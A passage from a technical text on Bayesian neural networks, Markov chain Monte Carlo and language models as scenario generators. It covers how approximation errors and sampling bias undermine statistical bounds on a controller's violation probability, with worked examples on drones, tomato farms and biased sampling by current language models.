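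For a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, a step size of 0.1 gives consecutive values a correlation of 0.95. With exact slopes, the chain's long-run variance is 1.03, close to the correct value of 1, but slope estimates with a standard deviation of 10 raise it to 3.6. A violation that occurs when the weight exceeds 3 has probability 0.13% under the posterior and 5.7% under the chain with noisy slopes. Here the chain overestimates the risk, but it would underestimate it if the drone crashed only for weights near zero. Wide gaps between draws or separate runs reduce the dependence between draws but don't remove this bias.

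*Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* warns that both SGLD and Laplace tend to concentrate on a single peak of the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs as a reference and found that deep ensembles matched its predictions about as closely as SGLD did, and more closely than standard variational inference. A method labelled Bayesian is therefore not necessarily a better approximation than an ensemble.

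### Why variational training can omit a region

Variational training minimises KL(q, posterior), which is the average of ln(q/posterior) over weights drawn from q. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by a constant called the evidence. Substituting this gives

KL(q, posterior) = KL(q, prior) − (average log-likelihood under q) + ln(evidence).

The evidence is intractable, but it doesn't depend on q, so training can leave it out and minimise the other two terms, which are estimated by drawing weights from q. If q gives some region almost no probability, these estimates contain no information about how well the networks there fit the data, and nothing in training moves q towards them.

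Often q could not cover every region of the posterior even if training found them all. Suppose the posterior for one weight has two equally probable peaks, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1, at −4 and 4. If q is a single Gaussian that matches the peak at 4, its density there is twice that of the posterior, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a standard deviation of about 3.5 and covers both, but its divergence is 1.87 nats because many of its samples fall between the peaks, where its density can be more than 800 times that of the posterior. Minimising the divergence therefore favours the Gaussian that leaves out half of the posterior.

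If the drone crashes in every network near −4 and in none near 4, the violation probability is 50% under the posterior and almost zero under the q that matches the peak at 4. The engineers could correct the bound if they knew the divergence, but training gives them only the log evidence minus the divergence, and the log evidence is unknown. They can therefore tell which of two candidates for q is closer to the posterior, but not whether either is close enough.

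### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Foong and colleagues proved that in some networks no choice of q within the usual families can be accurate, however good the training. Their result concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Let p and q be two inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and let r be a point between them that is closer to the origin than either. For any mean-field Gaussian distribution over the weights,

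variance of the output at r ≤ variance at p + variance at q.

(Only in this inequality are p and q inputs.) The same limit holds along certain lines parallel to an input axis. For Monte Carlo dropout that does not drop inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so along any line segment it is largest at an endpoint.

The dropout proof is short. The output is a sum of hidden units, each multiplied by its own random weight, plus a constant. Since the random weights are independent, the variance of the output is a sum of terms of the form

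(variance of the weight) × (value of the hidden unit)².

A hidden unit's output is zero up to some boundary and then rises linearly, so its square is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Correlations between weights could contribute negative terms and let the variance rise in the middle, but these families exclude such correlations. In the mean-field case the first layer is also random, which adds a term that Foong and colleagues bound separately.

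Suppose engineers have recorded drone flights in light and strong wind, at −1 and 1 in standardised units, and want to fly in moderate wind, at 0. The model predicts the drone's sideways drift with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres at both recorded wind speeds. In moderate wind, the standard deviation can then be at most 0.14 metres for a mean-field model with one hidden layer, and at most 0.1 metres for a dropout model. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 2% of the mean-field networks predict a drift a metre or more from the average. If the exact posterior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, it gives this event a probability of 32%.

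If such a drift would cause a crash, the engineers could obtain a valid 2% bound for q even though the drone crashes in nearly a third of the worlds consistent with the data. A controller that avoids states where the sampled networks disagree would not avoid moderate wind either, because the networks agree there.

Variational inference and dropout can miss uncertainty between clusters of data that exact inference captures. Foong and colleagues used both methods to train networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points, then compared them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with exact inference for an infinitely wide network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide network were much less certain between the clusters than near them, while the variational and dropout models were as confident between the clusters as near them.

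Deeper networks can in principle avoid the problem. Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers, both families can match any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance over a bounded region as closely as desired. But the theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately, not the relationships between predictions at different inputs, which matter because a rollout passes through many inputs. In the mean-field construction used for the proof, one hidden unit supplies the mean and another supplies the standard deviation, which is multiplied by a random output weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The same random weight applies at every input, so a sampled network that predicts too much drift in one state predicts too much in all of them.

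Training also has to find a good q. In experiments by Foong and colleagues, extra layers did not remove the overconfidence, and the predicted standard deviations between the clusters were often about ten times too small. When they started training from a q that already had suitable uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty. They conclude that the variational objective causes at least part of the problem.

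Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, is more optimistic about depth, and argues that simple distributions over a deep network's weights can produce complex distributions over its predictions. Farquhar shows a three-layer network with significant uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. Farquhar would judge an approximation by how useful it is for a particular task. That is sensible for prediction, but a small loss of uncertainty between clusters may matter a great deal when the task is to bound a rare failure.

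The gap can also lead engineers to collect the wrong data. Foong and colleagues added 50 measurements from a naval propulsion dataset with 14 inputs, always taking the point where the model's predictions were least certain. For the infinitely wide network with exact inference, this reduced the test error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for randomly chosen points. For the mean-field network with one hidden layer, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average, because no points were selected from whole clusters near the middle of the data. With four hidden layers, the mean-field network's error was 0.31, almost the same as for random choice.

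### Tests of Bayesian updating

Exact Bayesian updating has properties that researchers can test without knowing the posterior. Updating on Monday's flights and then on Tuesday's must give the same result as updating on both together. Predictions must also be coherent, meaning that they don't change on average when the model updates on data drawn from its own predictions. In the road example, the probability of a skid starts at 0.5, rises to 0.68 after a skid, and falls to 0.32 after a drive without one. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5.

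Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested variational inference, Laplace, SWAG and SGLD on artificial regression problems and real image classification. They found strong evidence that these methods update inconsistently, forget old data when data arrive in sequence, and violate coherence. Some models behaved as if they had seen new data when they had not. Reason and colleagues explain that the coherence test has a model generate new data, updates the model on that data, and compares its scores on a test set before and after the update.

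A method that fails these tests cannot be producing exact posteriors from one fixed prior and likelihood. Under an exact posterior, the expected violation probability after the next batch of data equals the current one. With an incoherent method, retraining the model on data it generated itself might lower the probability from 2% to 1% without any new flight data. Engineers should therefore present any safety bound from these methods as a bound for the fitted q.

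Forgetting alone is weaker evidence against a particular approximation. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, fitted a density to the samples, and used it as the prior for the next task. The networks still forgot earlier tasks, though the fitted density was itself an approximation. They also show that a wrong model can learn poorly in sequence even with exact inference.

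Reason and colleagues developed a measure of how incoherent a method is. They repeatedly update a model on data it generated, then divide the squared average shift in its predictions by the variance of the shifts. The ratio is zero for exact updating. On real tabular data, the Laplace approximation was nearly coherent. But ordinary logistic regression with a single set of fitted weights was about as coherent, even though it has no uncertainty about its weights, so a low ratio is poor evidence of coverage.

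Another experiment used two formulas for choosing which data to collect next. The formulas always agree under exact updating, but for eight approximate models, including variational, Laplace and dropout models, they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model.

### Scenarios for a predictive controller

*A Learning- and Scenario-based MPC Design for Nonlinear Systems in LPV Framework* (Bao, Abbas and Mohammadpour Velni, 2023) uses a Bayesian neural network to supply scenarios to a model predictive controller. At each step, the controller simulates the next few steps, chooses the best sequence of actions and carries out only the first. In one simulation, the controller must bring the lower of two connected tanks to a level of 115 centimetres by pumping liquid into the upper one, without exceeding either tank's limits.

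Bao and colleagues use a network trained by mean-field variational inference to predict the next levels. They draw 5,000 models from it, too many for the controller to consider at every step, so they sort the models into three clusters and keep only the centres. They then add two extreme scenarios, one on each side of the average model, and the controller must respect the limits in all five. The binomial formula doesn't apply to these scenarios because they aren't random draws. Averaging within a cluster can also hide a rare but dangerous model.

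Bao and colleagues base their safety certificate on a different argument. They assume that, with a probability chosen beforehand, the real next state always lies within a certain number of predicted standard deviations of the predicted mean. They also use a lemma that enough sampled models will enclose the real trajectory, though it doesn't give the number required. Their theorem then guarantees that the real system stays within its limits with the chosen probability. Unlike a violation bound for q, the certificate therefore applies to the real system, but only if the learned model is as accurate as they assume.

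Bao and colleagues propose checking that assumption on test data. In their first example, a simple simulated system with two state variables, they kept 100 of the 500 recorded steps for testing, and none fell outside two standard deviations. If the 100 steps were independent, this would limit the probability of a miss to 6.7% per step, with 99.9% confidence. The limit for at least one miss over the controller's ten-step horizon would be 67%. The steps came from a single trajectory, so even these limits may be too low. Conditions also changed more slowly during recording than when the controller was running, so the test data don't represent the conditions of use.

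For the tanks, 96% of the states lay within 0.1 standard deviations of the predicted mean, compared with the 8% expected from a well-calibrated Gaussian model. The network was far too uncertain about typical steps, whereas Foong and colleagues found overconfidence between clusters. But the two extreme scenarios were also only 0.1 standard deviations from the average model. If the assumption uses the same multiplier of 0.1 for the predicted levels, about 4% of steps violate it.

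The simulated controllers nevertheless kept both systems within their limits. The engineers could add a violation bound for q by holding the controller fixed and testing it in new networks drawn from q.

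## Markov chain samples from a posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a random sequence of world models. The distribution of the latest model approaches the exact posterior as the sequence gets longer, whereas variational inference is restricted to a fixed family of distributions. The draws in a finite sequence still depend on one another and on where the sequence began.

### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

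Many MCMC methods build on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Let π(x) be the posterior density of a world model x. From its current model x, the chain takes one step as follows:

1. Draw a candidate y from a proposal distribution g(y | x), for instance by adding a little noise to x.
2. Calculate the acceptance probability, which is the smaller of 1 and π(y) g(x | y) / (π(x) g(y | x)).
3. Move to y with that probability. Otherwise stay at x and record x again.

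The engineers can calculate this ratio without knowing the evidence, because it appears in both π(y) and π(x) and cancels.

To see why the posterior is the limit, suppose that the current model already follows π. The density of being at x and then moving to y is

min(π(x) g(y | x), π(y) g(x | y)).

Exchanging x and y leaves this unchanged, so the chain moves from x to y as often as from y to x, and the next model also follows π. A chain that starts from a different distribution still approaches π if it can reach every part of the posterior and doesn't run in a fixed cycle.

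The road example has only two world models, and after one skid the posterior is 0.2 for the dry road and 0.8 for the slippery one. Suppose the sampler proposes either road with equal probability at each step. It always accepts a move from dry to slippery, and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A chain that starts on the dry road is on the slippery one with probability 0.50 after one step, 0.69 after two and 0.76 after three. The remaining difference from 0.8 is bias due to the starting point, which users reduce by discarding the first draws as burn-in.

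The autocorrelation r_k is the correlation between draws k steps apart, which is 0.375^k for this chain. For estimating an average, n draws are worth

n / (1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + …))

independent ones. This is the effective sample size, and it is about 455 for 1,000 draws of the road chain. As with clustered scenarios, it is not valid in the zero-violation formula. Thinning (keeping only every k-th draw) reduces the correlation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, advise against routine thinning for neural networks because it throws away information and disk space is cheap. That is good advice for estimating averages, but the binomial formula needs independent draws more than it needs many.

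Recording x again after a rejection is essential. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (Lefringhausen, Springer and Hirche, 2025) print pseudocode that adds a draw to the list only when the chain accepts a proposal. Following it literally would put the dry road in 29% of the draws instead of 20%. Both papers describe the correct rule in their text, so the mistake may be only in the pseudocode. The second paper also notes that if the model is a differential equation, errors in solving it numerically slightly shift the distribution the chain approaches.

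### Particle MCMC for controllers

Robert Lefringhausen's group at the Technical University of Munich uses MCMC draws as scenarios for testing controllers. Their systems have hidden states as well as unknown dynamics. A grower can measure a crop's biomass, for example, but not the internal variable that determines when the plants start to age. The group has to estimate the dynamics and the hidden states together, because an error in one changes the estimate of the other.

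In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) sample from the posterior with particle MCMC. They rejected variational methods because the approximation error is hard to quantify. For each candidate set of parameters, a particle filter simulates many possible histories of the hidden state, called particles. It weights each particle by how well the particle fits the measurements, and replaces poor particles with copies of good ones. The weights give an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, which replaces the exact likelihood in the acceptance ratio. The chain still converges to the exact posterior, even with few particles, because it keeps the same estimate until it accepts new parameters. But if that estimate is much too high, the chain may reject every candidate for a long time.

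Particle Gibbs instead alternates between drawing a history given the parameters and drawing new parameters given the history. In *MCMC for State Space Models*, Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025) show that updating the history one time step at a time slows the chain when successive hidden states are strongly dependent, and they recommend updating whole blocks of time steps together.

Each draw that the engineers keep contains a set of parameters and a current hidden state. They add random future disturbances, simulate the controller forward, and check whether it breaks a constraint. Suppose that V of the K validation scenarios are violations, and let ε be the Clopper-Pearson bound for this count. Theorem 4 of the 2026 paper states that, with confidence at least 1 − β, the violation probability under the posterior predictive distribution is at most ε. It makes three assumptions:

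- The true parameters and initial state are draws from the prior.
- The K samples are independent draws from the posterior.
- The controller does not depend on the validation scenarios.

The assumptions about the samples and the controller give V a binomial distribution, as the Clopper-Pearson bound requires. The assumption about the prior lets us apply the result to the real system, because a system drawn from the prior has, given its data, the same distribution as the scenarios.

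Fresh scenarios keep the controller independent of the test, but independent draws from the posterior are much harder to obtain. Lefringhausen and colleagues choose the length of the burn-in using empirical diagnostics and acknowledge that "no rigorous guarantees exist for the required length".

### Tomatoes in a vertical farm

The test case for the method is a simulated indoor tomato farm. The controller sets temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide each day, and must reach a yield of 8 kilograms per square metre after 100 days at the lowest cost. Six parameters of the crop model are unknown, and the only measurement is a noisy estimate of biomass. In each of 200 runs, the method used 75 days of data to plan the remaining 25, with a permitted risk of 5% and a confidence error of 0.001.

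The planner optimised its inputs on 400 scenarios and then tested them on 5,000 others, each from a separate Markov chain. If the plan failed the test, the planner put more weight on avoiding a shortfall and tried again. It could make up to eight attempts, each allotted an eighth of the confidence error.

| Planner | Runs with a plan | Plans that missed the yield | Median cost relative to perfect knowledge |
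|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior scenarios | 155 of 200 | 0 of 155 | 1.24 |
| Prior scenarios, ignoring the data | 0 of 200 | – | – |
| Single best estimate, ignoring uncertainty | 191 of 200 | 119 of 191 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of the crop | 192 of 200 | – | 1 |

When the planner updated the posterior and replanned every five days, it still met the yield in all 155 of those runs, and its median cost fell from 24% to 14% above the cost with perfect knowledge.

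The failures of the planner that ignores uncertainty are strong evidence for using a posterior. It is harder to interpret the fact that none of the 155 plans missed the yield. The median violation bound was 4.0%, which corresponds to a plan failing in about 3% of its 5,000 scenarios. If the true crops were distributed like the scenarios, about four of the plans should have missed the yield, and the chance of no misses would be roughly 1% to 3%. The result may have been luck, or the chains may not have fully converged and may have produced crops that were more varied than the posterior, which would make the test too strict. Incomplete convergence could equally make a test too lenient.

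The simulation also drew the true crops from the prior, so the first assumption held by design. It might not hold on a real farm, since the researchers fitted this prior to two varieties of tomato and five of legumes.

### Thinning or separate chains

The group's earlier papers used thinning. In *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 consecutive draws, saw that the autocorrelations of all 16 quantities had dropped considerably by lag 50, and then kept only every 50th draw. They optimised a plan on 200 scenarios and computed an upper bound on its probability of violating a constraint, at a confidence error of 1%. Over 81 successful runs, the bound averaged 11.0% and the plan violated a constraint in four runs (4.9%). That result is compatible with a true rate from 1.4% to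 12.2%, so the experiment could not have revealed a moderate error in the bound.

In a 2025 paper on barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system will never leave a safe region, Lefringhausen and colleagues discarded 150 draws between each pair they kept. Of 50 candidate certificates, 36 passed a test on 232 posterior draws, and all 36 were valid for the true system. The paper's formula requires 232 draws for a bound of 5% at a confidence error of 0.001. Because the researchers fixed each candidate before testing it, they could have used the zero-violation formula, which requires only 135.

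An autocorrelation plot is not precise enough to show that the draws are as independent as these bounds require. Dependence raises the confidence error from β to β + η, where η is at most (K − 1) b(k) for K scenarios and mixing coefficient b(k). For the 200 scenarios in the 2023 paper, this bound keeps η below 1% only if b(k) is at most 0.00005. If the draws are Gaussian, b(k) is about a third of the autocorrelation, so the autocorrelation would have to be below 0.00016. But an autocorrelation estimated from 10,000 draws has a random error of at least about 0.01, some 60 times that limit.

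A larger gap may solve this with little extra computation. If the autocorrelation were 0.05 at lag 50 and kept shrinking at the same exponential rate, it would be 0.000125 at lag 150. However, the chain may also move between regions too slowly for the plot to show, in which case extrapolating from the plot is unreliable.

Separate chains with independent starting points, as in the farm experiment, make the draws independent, but each chain keeps its burn-in bias. If d is the total variation distance between the distribution of a chain's last draw and the posterior, a violation bound ε from these draws becomes ε + d for the posterior. Running more chains doesn't reduce d. In the road example, three-step chains that start on the dry road would end there about 24% of the time instead of 20%, whether we ran 5,000 chains or five million.

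Separate chains also take a lot of computing time. In the farm experiment, sampling took 99 of the average 108 minutes per run on eight processor cores. When new measurements arrive, Lefringhausen and colleagues save time by continuing each chain from its last draw, with a shorter burn-in.

The chains are not perfectly independent in practice. They share information while the method tunes the proposals, and each new validation set continues the chains that produced the previous one. The planner uses the previous result to revise its plan, so if the chains have moved too little, the new set repeats nearly the same test.

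### A mode that no chain visits

Burn-in bias can be large even when nothing looks wrong. Suppose the posterior for one parameter of the drone's environment has two modes. One is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and holds 90% of the probability. The other has the same shape but a mean of 20, and holds the remaining 10%. The drone crashes in every world from the smaller mode and in none from the larger, so the violation probability is 10%.

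The engineers run 5,000 chains of 10,000 steps each. They find the larger mode by optimisation and start every chain at an independent random draw from it. Each proposal raises or lowers the parameter by at most 3.

To reach the other mode, a chain would have to land between 8.5 and 11.5, since no step is long enough to jump over this interval. The posterior probability of the interval is about 10⁻¹⁷. The chain's starting density is at most 1/0.9 times the posterior density, and its density stays within this bound after every step because a Metropolis-Hastings step leaves the posterior unchanged. The chance that any of the 50 million steps lands in the interval is therefore less than one in a billion.

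The violation probability under the posterior is 10%, but the 5,000 final draws contain no crash. From these draws, the engineers obtain a violation bound of 0.28% at a confidence error of one in a million. This bound is correct for the distribution that the chains sampled, but not for the posterior. The usual diagnostics still look excellent. Autocorrelation falls close to zero within about 20 steps. The R-hat statistic, which compares the pooled variance of all draws with the average variance within each chain, is almost exactly 1, as it should be when chains agree. Longer runs of the same chains would look just as good.

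Here the distance d is 0.1, and adding it would give a valid bound of 10.28%. But the engineers can't estimate d from these chains, because the chains would have looked the same if the smaller mode did not exist.

Starting the chains far apart gives the engineers a better chance of noticing that the chains don't move between modes. If half of them started near each mode, R-hat would be about 10, a clear warning. But the chains would still never cross, so half of the final worlds would produce a crash, when the correct share is a tenth. Spread-out starts can also miss a mode that is narrow or attracts few chains. If only one random start in 10,000 leads to it, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 chains all miss it.

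### Sampling the weights of neural networks

Neural networks have far more parameters than a crop model, and their posteriors have many modes. For years, researchers doubted that a Markov chain could explore such a posterior. *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, predicted that even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would hardly mix on a ResNet, a common image-recognition network.

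Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lower where the posterior probability is higher. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion using the slope of the log posterior, and accepts or rejects the end point. The end point can therefore be far from the current weights and still have a good chance of acceptance.

In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues ran this method on hundreds of specialised processors for millions of passes through the training data. The sampled networks predicted better than deep ensembles but did surprisingly poorly on corrupted data. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and for 98% on a set of film reviews. But R-hat was very large for some individual weights.

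*This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, an undated forum post, quotes these figures and argues that the chains did not cover the posterior properly. According to the post, they may have jumped quickly between basins without spending enough time in the large ones, and good agreement between predictions would not reveal this. The post assumes that the sampled networks generalised worse than ordinary ones, but Izmailov and colleagues report the opposite, except on corrupted data.

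Poor mixing of the weights is not necessarily a problem for a violation bound. Reordering the hidden units in a layer changes the weights but not the network's predictions, so a chain needs to visit only one of the roughly 20 trillion orderings of a 16-unit layer. The post's objection still applies to basins in which the networks behave differently, because the chain has to sample those in the right proportions. R-hat on test images can't establish that it does, just as it couldn't reveal the missing mode in the drone example.

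Later experiments confirmed that chains on neural networks often stay near their starting points. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that many chains got stuck almost immediately when the networks used ReLU units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with fixed settings beat a simple linear model in only 1% of experiments, although a self-tuning version did much better. Increasing the warm-up from 10,000 to 100,000 steps almost never helped, but starting each chain from a separately trained network did.

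Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling from a good starting point takes about as long as training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They cite successful sampling of networks with up to 73 million weights, and of 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a language model. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for optimism about larger networks. Their posteriors seem less fragmented because the same function can be spread over redundant units in many ways.

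These advances mostly concern prediction, which is not enough for a violation bound. A typical sampler in this work runs ten chains from ten trained networks and keeps 1,000 draws from each. If none of the 10,000 draws produces a violation, the violation bound at β = 0.001 is still 50%, the same as for a deep ensemble of ten networks. If the chains also stay in the basins where they began, the draws cover those basins in the same proportions as a deep ensemble.

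Sommer and Rügamer also recommend leaving out the accept-or-reject step in large networks, because it would reject almost every candidate. As with SGLD, the chain's limiting distribution is then not exactly the posterior, but they argue that this error is usually smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few draws. They concede that "No one can guarantee convergence in practice" for such networks within a realistic computing budget.

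### Exact draws from coupled chains

Coupling chains, which means running them with shared random numbers so that they tend to meet, can remove the burn-in bias completely. In the road example, one chain starts on each road, and both use the same proposals and the same random numbers for acceptance. If the proposal is the slippery road, both chains end up there. If it is the dry road, both end up there with probability 0.25. The chains therefore have a 0.625 probability of meeting at each step, meet after 1.6 steps on average, and stay together from then on.

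In 1996, James Propp and David Wilson published a perfect sampling algorithm called coupling from the past. It starts a chain from every possible world model at some time in the past and runs them all to the present. If they have all merged by then, a chain that had been running forever would be at the same model, so that model is an exact draw from the posterior. If they haven't merged, the algorithm starts further back and reuses the same random numbers for the later steps. Repeating the whole procedure with new random numbers gives independent exact draws, so the binomial formula for sampling error applies to estimates of posterior probabilities.

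Following chains from every possible start is difficult because continuous parameters allow infinitely many starts. The method is practical when the models can be put in an order that the chains preserve, since only the chains from the highest and lowest models then need to be followed. Neural networks and most models of physical systems have no known order like this. The running time is also random, and users who abandon slow runs reintroduce bias. In the two-mode example, chains from the two modes would practically never merge, so the algorithm would not finish, which is much safer than wrongly indicating that the chains had converged.

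A cheaper method, which Pierre Jacob, John O'Leary and Yves Atchadé developed, uses only two chains, X and Y, with Y one step behind. Let h be 1 for a world in which the controller fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the violation probability is

h(X_k) + (h(X_(k+1)) − h(Y_k)) + (h(X_(k+2)) − h(Y_(k+1))) + …

Since X_k and Y_k have the same distribution, the terms cancel on average and leave the long-run value of h, which is the violation probability under the posterior. Once the chains meet, every later difference is zero, so the sum is finite. The estimate is unbiased for any burn-in k. However, it is not a draw from the posterior and can be negative or greater than 1, so the binomial formula doesn't apply. The engineers need another inequality, which requires some limit on how widely the estimates vary.

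The meeting times also bound the burn-in bias. The distance d after t steps is at most the average of max(0, T − t − 1), where T is the leading chain's step when the two chains meet. Engineers could estimate this average from many pairs and add it to the violation bound from separate chains.

In the two-mode example, though, pairs that start near the larger mode would meet within a few dozen steps, and the estimates of the violation probability and d would both be zero. The true averages are much larger because of runs in which one chain crosses to the other mode before the two meet, but these runs are too rare for anyone to see. Pairs that start in different modes would fail to meet, so the engineers would notice the problem.

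## Language models as scenario generators

Language models can write scenarios that a numerical simulator has no variables for. Engineers can describe the delivery drone, ask for a flight over a busy town, and get a scenario in which a street market covers the landing site or a customer grabs the parcel too early. They can also ask for simulated users to test an AI agent. To compute a violation bound from such scenarios, they need to know which distribution the scenarios come from and whether the draws are independent.

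A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and an ordinary random-number generator picks one. A setting called the temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the pick. When the weights, prompt and settings are fixed, every possible response therefore has a definite probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities.

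### Repeated calls, lists and several models

Engineers who want 200 scenarios can send the same prompt 200 times, ask for a list of 200 in one response, or divide the requests among several models.

Repeated calls give independent draws from one distribution, so the binomial formula applies to them, but only if nothing changes between calls and nothing carries over from one call to the next. A provider may update the model without changing its name, a chat interface may add earlier responses to the prompt, and a fixed random seed may make every call return the same draw.

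Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested whether repeated calls are independent, using 2.51 million answers to estimation questions from 15 open-weight models. For each question and run, they subtracted the model's average error. The correlation between the remaining errors ranged from −0.010 to 0.032 across the models, as independent sampling implies. When they did not separate the runs, the correlation rose to as much as 0.65, because some models had used different versions of the prompt in different runs and answers from the same run shared a prompt.

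Rewording the prompt is harmless if every call picks its wording at random from a fixed set, because the calls are then independent draws from a single mixture of the wordings' distributions. If engineers instead reword the prompt in response to scenarios they have already seen, the draws no longer come from one distribution.

When a language model writes a list of scenarios, each scenario depends on the ones before it, because the model computes token probabilities from everything already written. Prompting several models gives samples from several distributions, but these may share the same mistakes.

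### A hazard that never appears

Independent samples are of little use if they come from the wrong distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, prompts that stated a distribution and asked for one draw from it. They sent each prompt 200 times at temperature 1. One prompt asked for answer A with probability 70% and answer B with probability 30%, and all 200 calls returned A. When they swapped the probabilities, all 200 returned B.

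Suppose A stands for a calm landing and B for a landing in a gust that always brings the drone down. The engineers see no crash in 200 independent scenarios, so the formula gives a violation bound of 3.4% at β = 0.001, but the risk stated in the prompt is 30%. If the scenarios had been drawn with that risk, the chance of 200 calm landings would have been about 1 in 10^31.

The bound is nevertheless correct for the distribution that GPT-4o samples from. Jang and colleagues also found that the natural logarithms of the network's probabilities for the two answers differed by 14.75. This makes the probability of B about 4 in 10 million, so the engineers would need about 2.5 million calls on average to see one gust. The total variation distance from the stated distribution is 0.3, and adding it gives a valid bound of 33.4%. But the engineers can calculate that distance only because the prompt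 stated the target distribution.

Raising the temperature hardly helps. The temperature divides the difference between the logarithms, so it would have to be about 17 for B to appear 30% of the time, and the interface's maximum is 2. At 2, B would appear only about once in 1,600 calls. The difference was only 6.5 when the prompt did not mention the 70% and 30%, so asking for B 30% of the time made it rarer.

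GPT-4o did no better when Jang and colleagues asked it for a random value. It returned 42 in 78% of requests for an integer from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for an integer from 1 to 10. When the prompt excluded 42, it returned 37 in 52% of requests.

Engineers would notice if a model returned the letter A 200 times, though they could miss the same collapse in full scenario descriptions that differ in street names and wording but all end in a calm landing. In some experiments that come close to this case, Jang and colleagues asked four smaller models for details of an imaginary person, such as the person's home city. The answers of one model, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of 0.38 nats, equivalent to about one and a half equally likely cities. Choosing one of ten paraphrases of the question at random raised this to about eleven cities, while random changes to spacing and punctuation made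 little difference.

### Results for newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five other models, again with 200 calls per prompt.

| Model | Most common integer from 1 to 100 | Its share of calls | Share of the most common answer on the 70/30 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 83% |
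| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 99% |

GPT-5.4 is clearly better than GPT-4o here. Its 200 integers included 59 different values, and a test on the 70/30 target would almost certainly have revealed the gust. But its samples still had a total variation distance of 0.5 from a target with two separate peaks and 0.295 from a uniform choice among five numbers.

The problem remains in a larger benchmark, *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), which has 448 problems that each ask for one outcome of a random process. In one, an engineer inspects six components with failure probabilities between 3% and 6%, and the model must give one possible number of failures. The probability of zero failures is 76%. The benchmark compares 100 independent answers to each problem with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test,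 which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. GPT-5.4 passed the test on 15.2% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.7%, and no model passed on more than 40%.

Even a pass would be weak evidence for a safety test. With these sample sizes and the benchmark's lenient threshold, a model fails only if the gap exceeds about 0.22. A model could therefore omit the most extreme 15% of outcomes and still usually pass.

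Thirty of these problems come closer to scenario generation than most experiments on language-model sampling because they describe practical systems with uncertain behaviour, such as a network with random delays or several programs competing for the same memory. However, each requires only a single outcome, whereas a driving scenario or a test of an AI agent needs a whole sequence of events.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how biased sampling can weaken an AI agent's security. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit the pattern. If the inspections were uniform, an attack on any server would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 independent calls, the models inspected some servers so rarely that an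 attacker who knew the pattern would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A test that used these models to choose which server to attack could similarly leave one server almost untested.

### How training narrows the distribution

Developers train a base language model to predict text, then instruction-tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on five stated distributions. With instruction tuning, the average total variation distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

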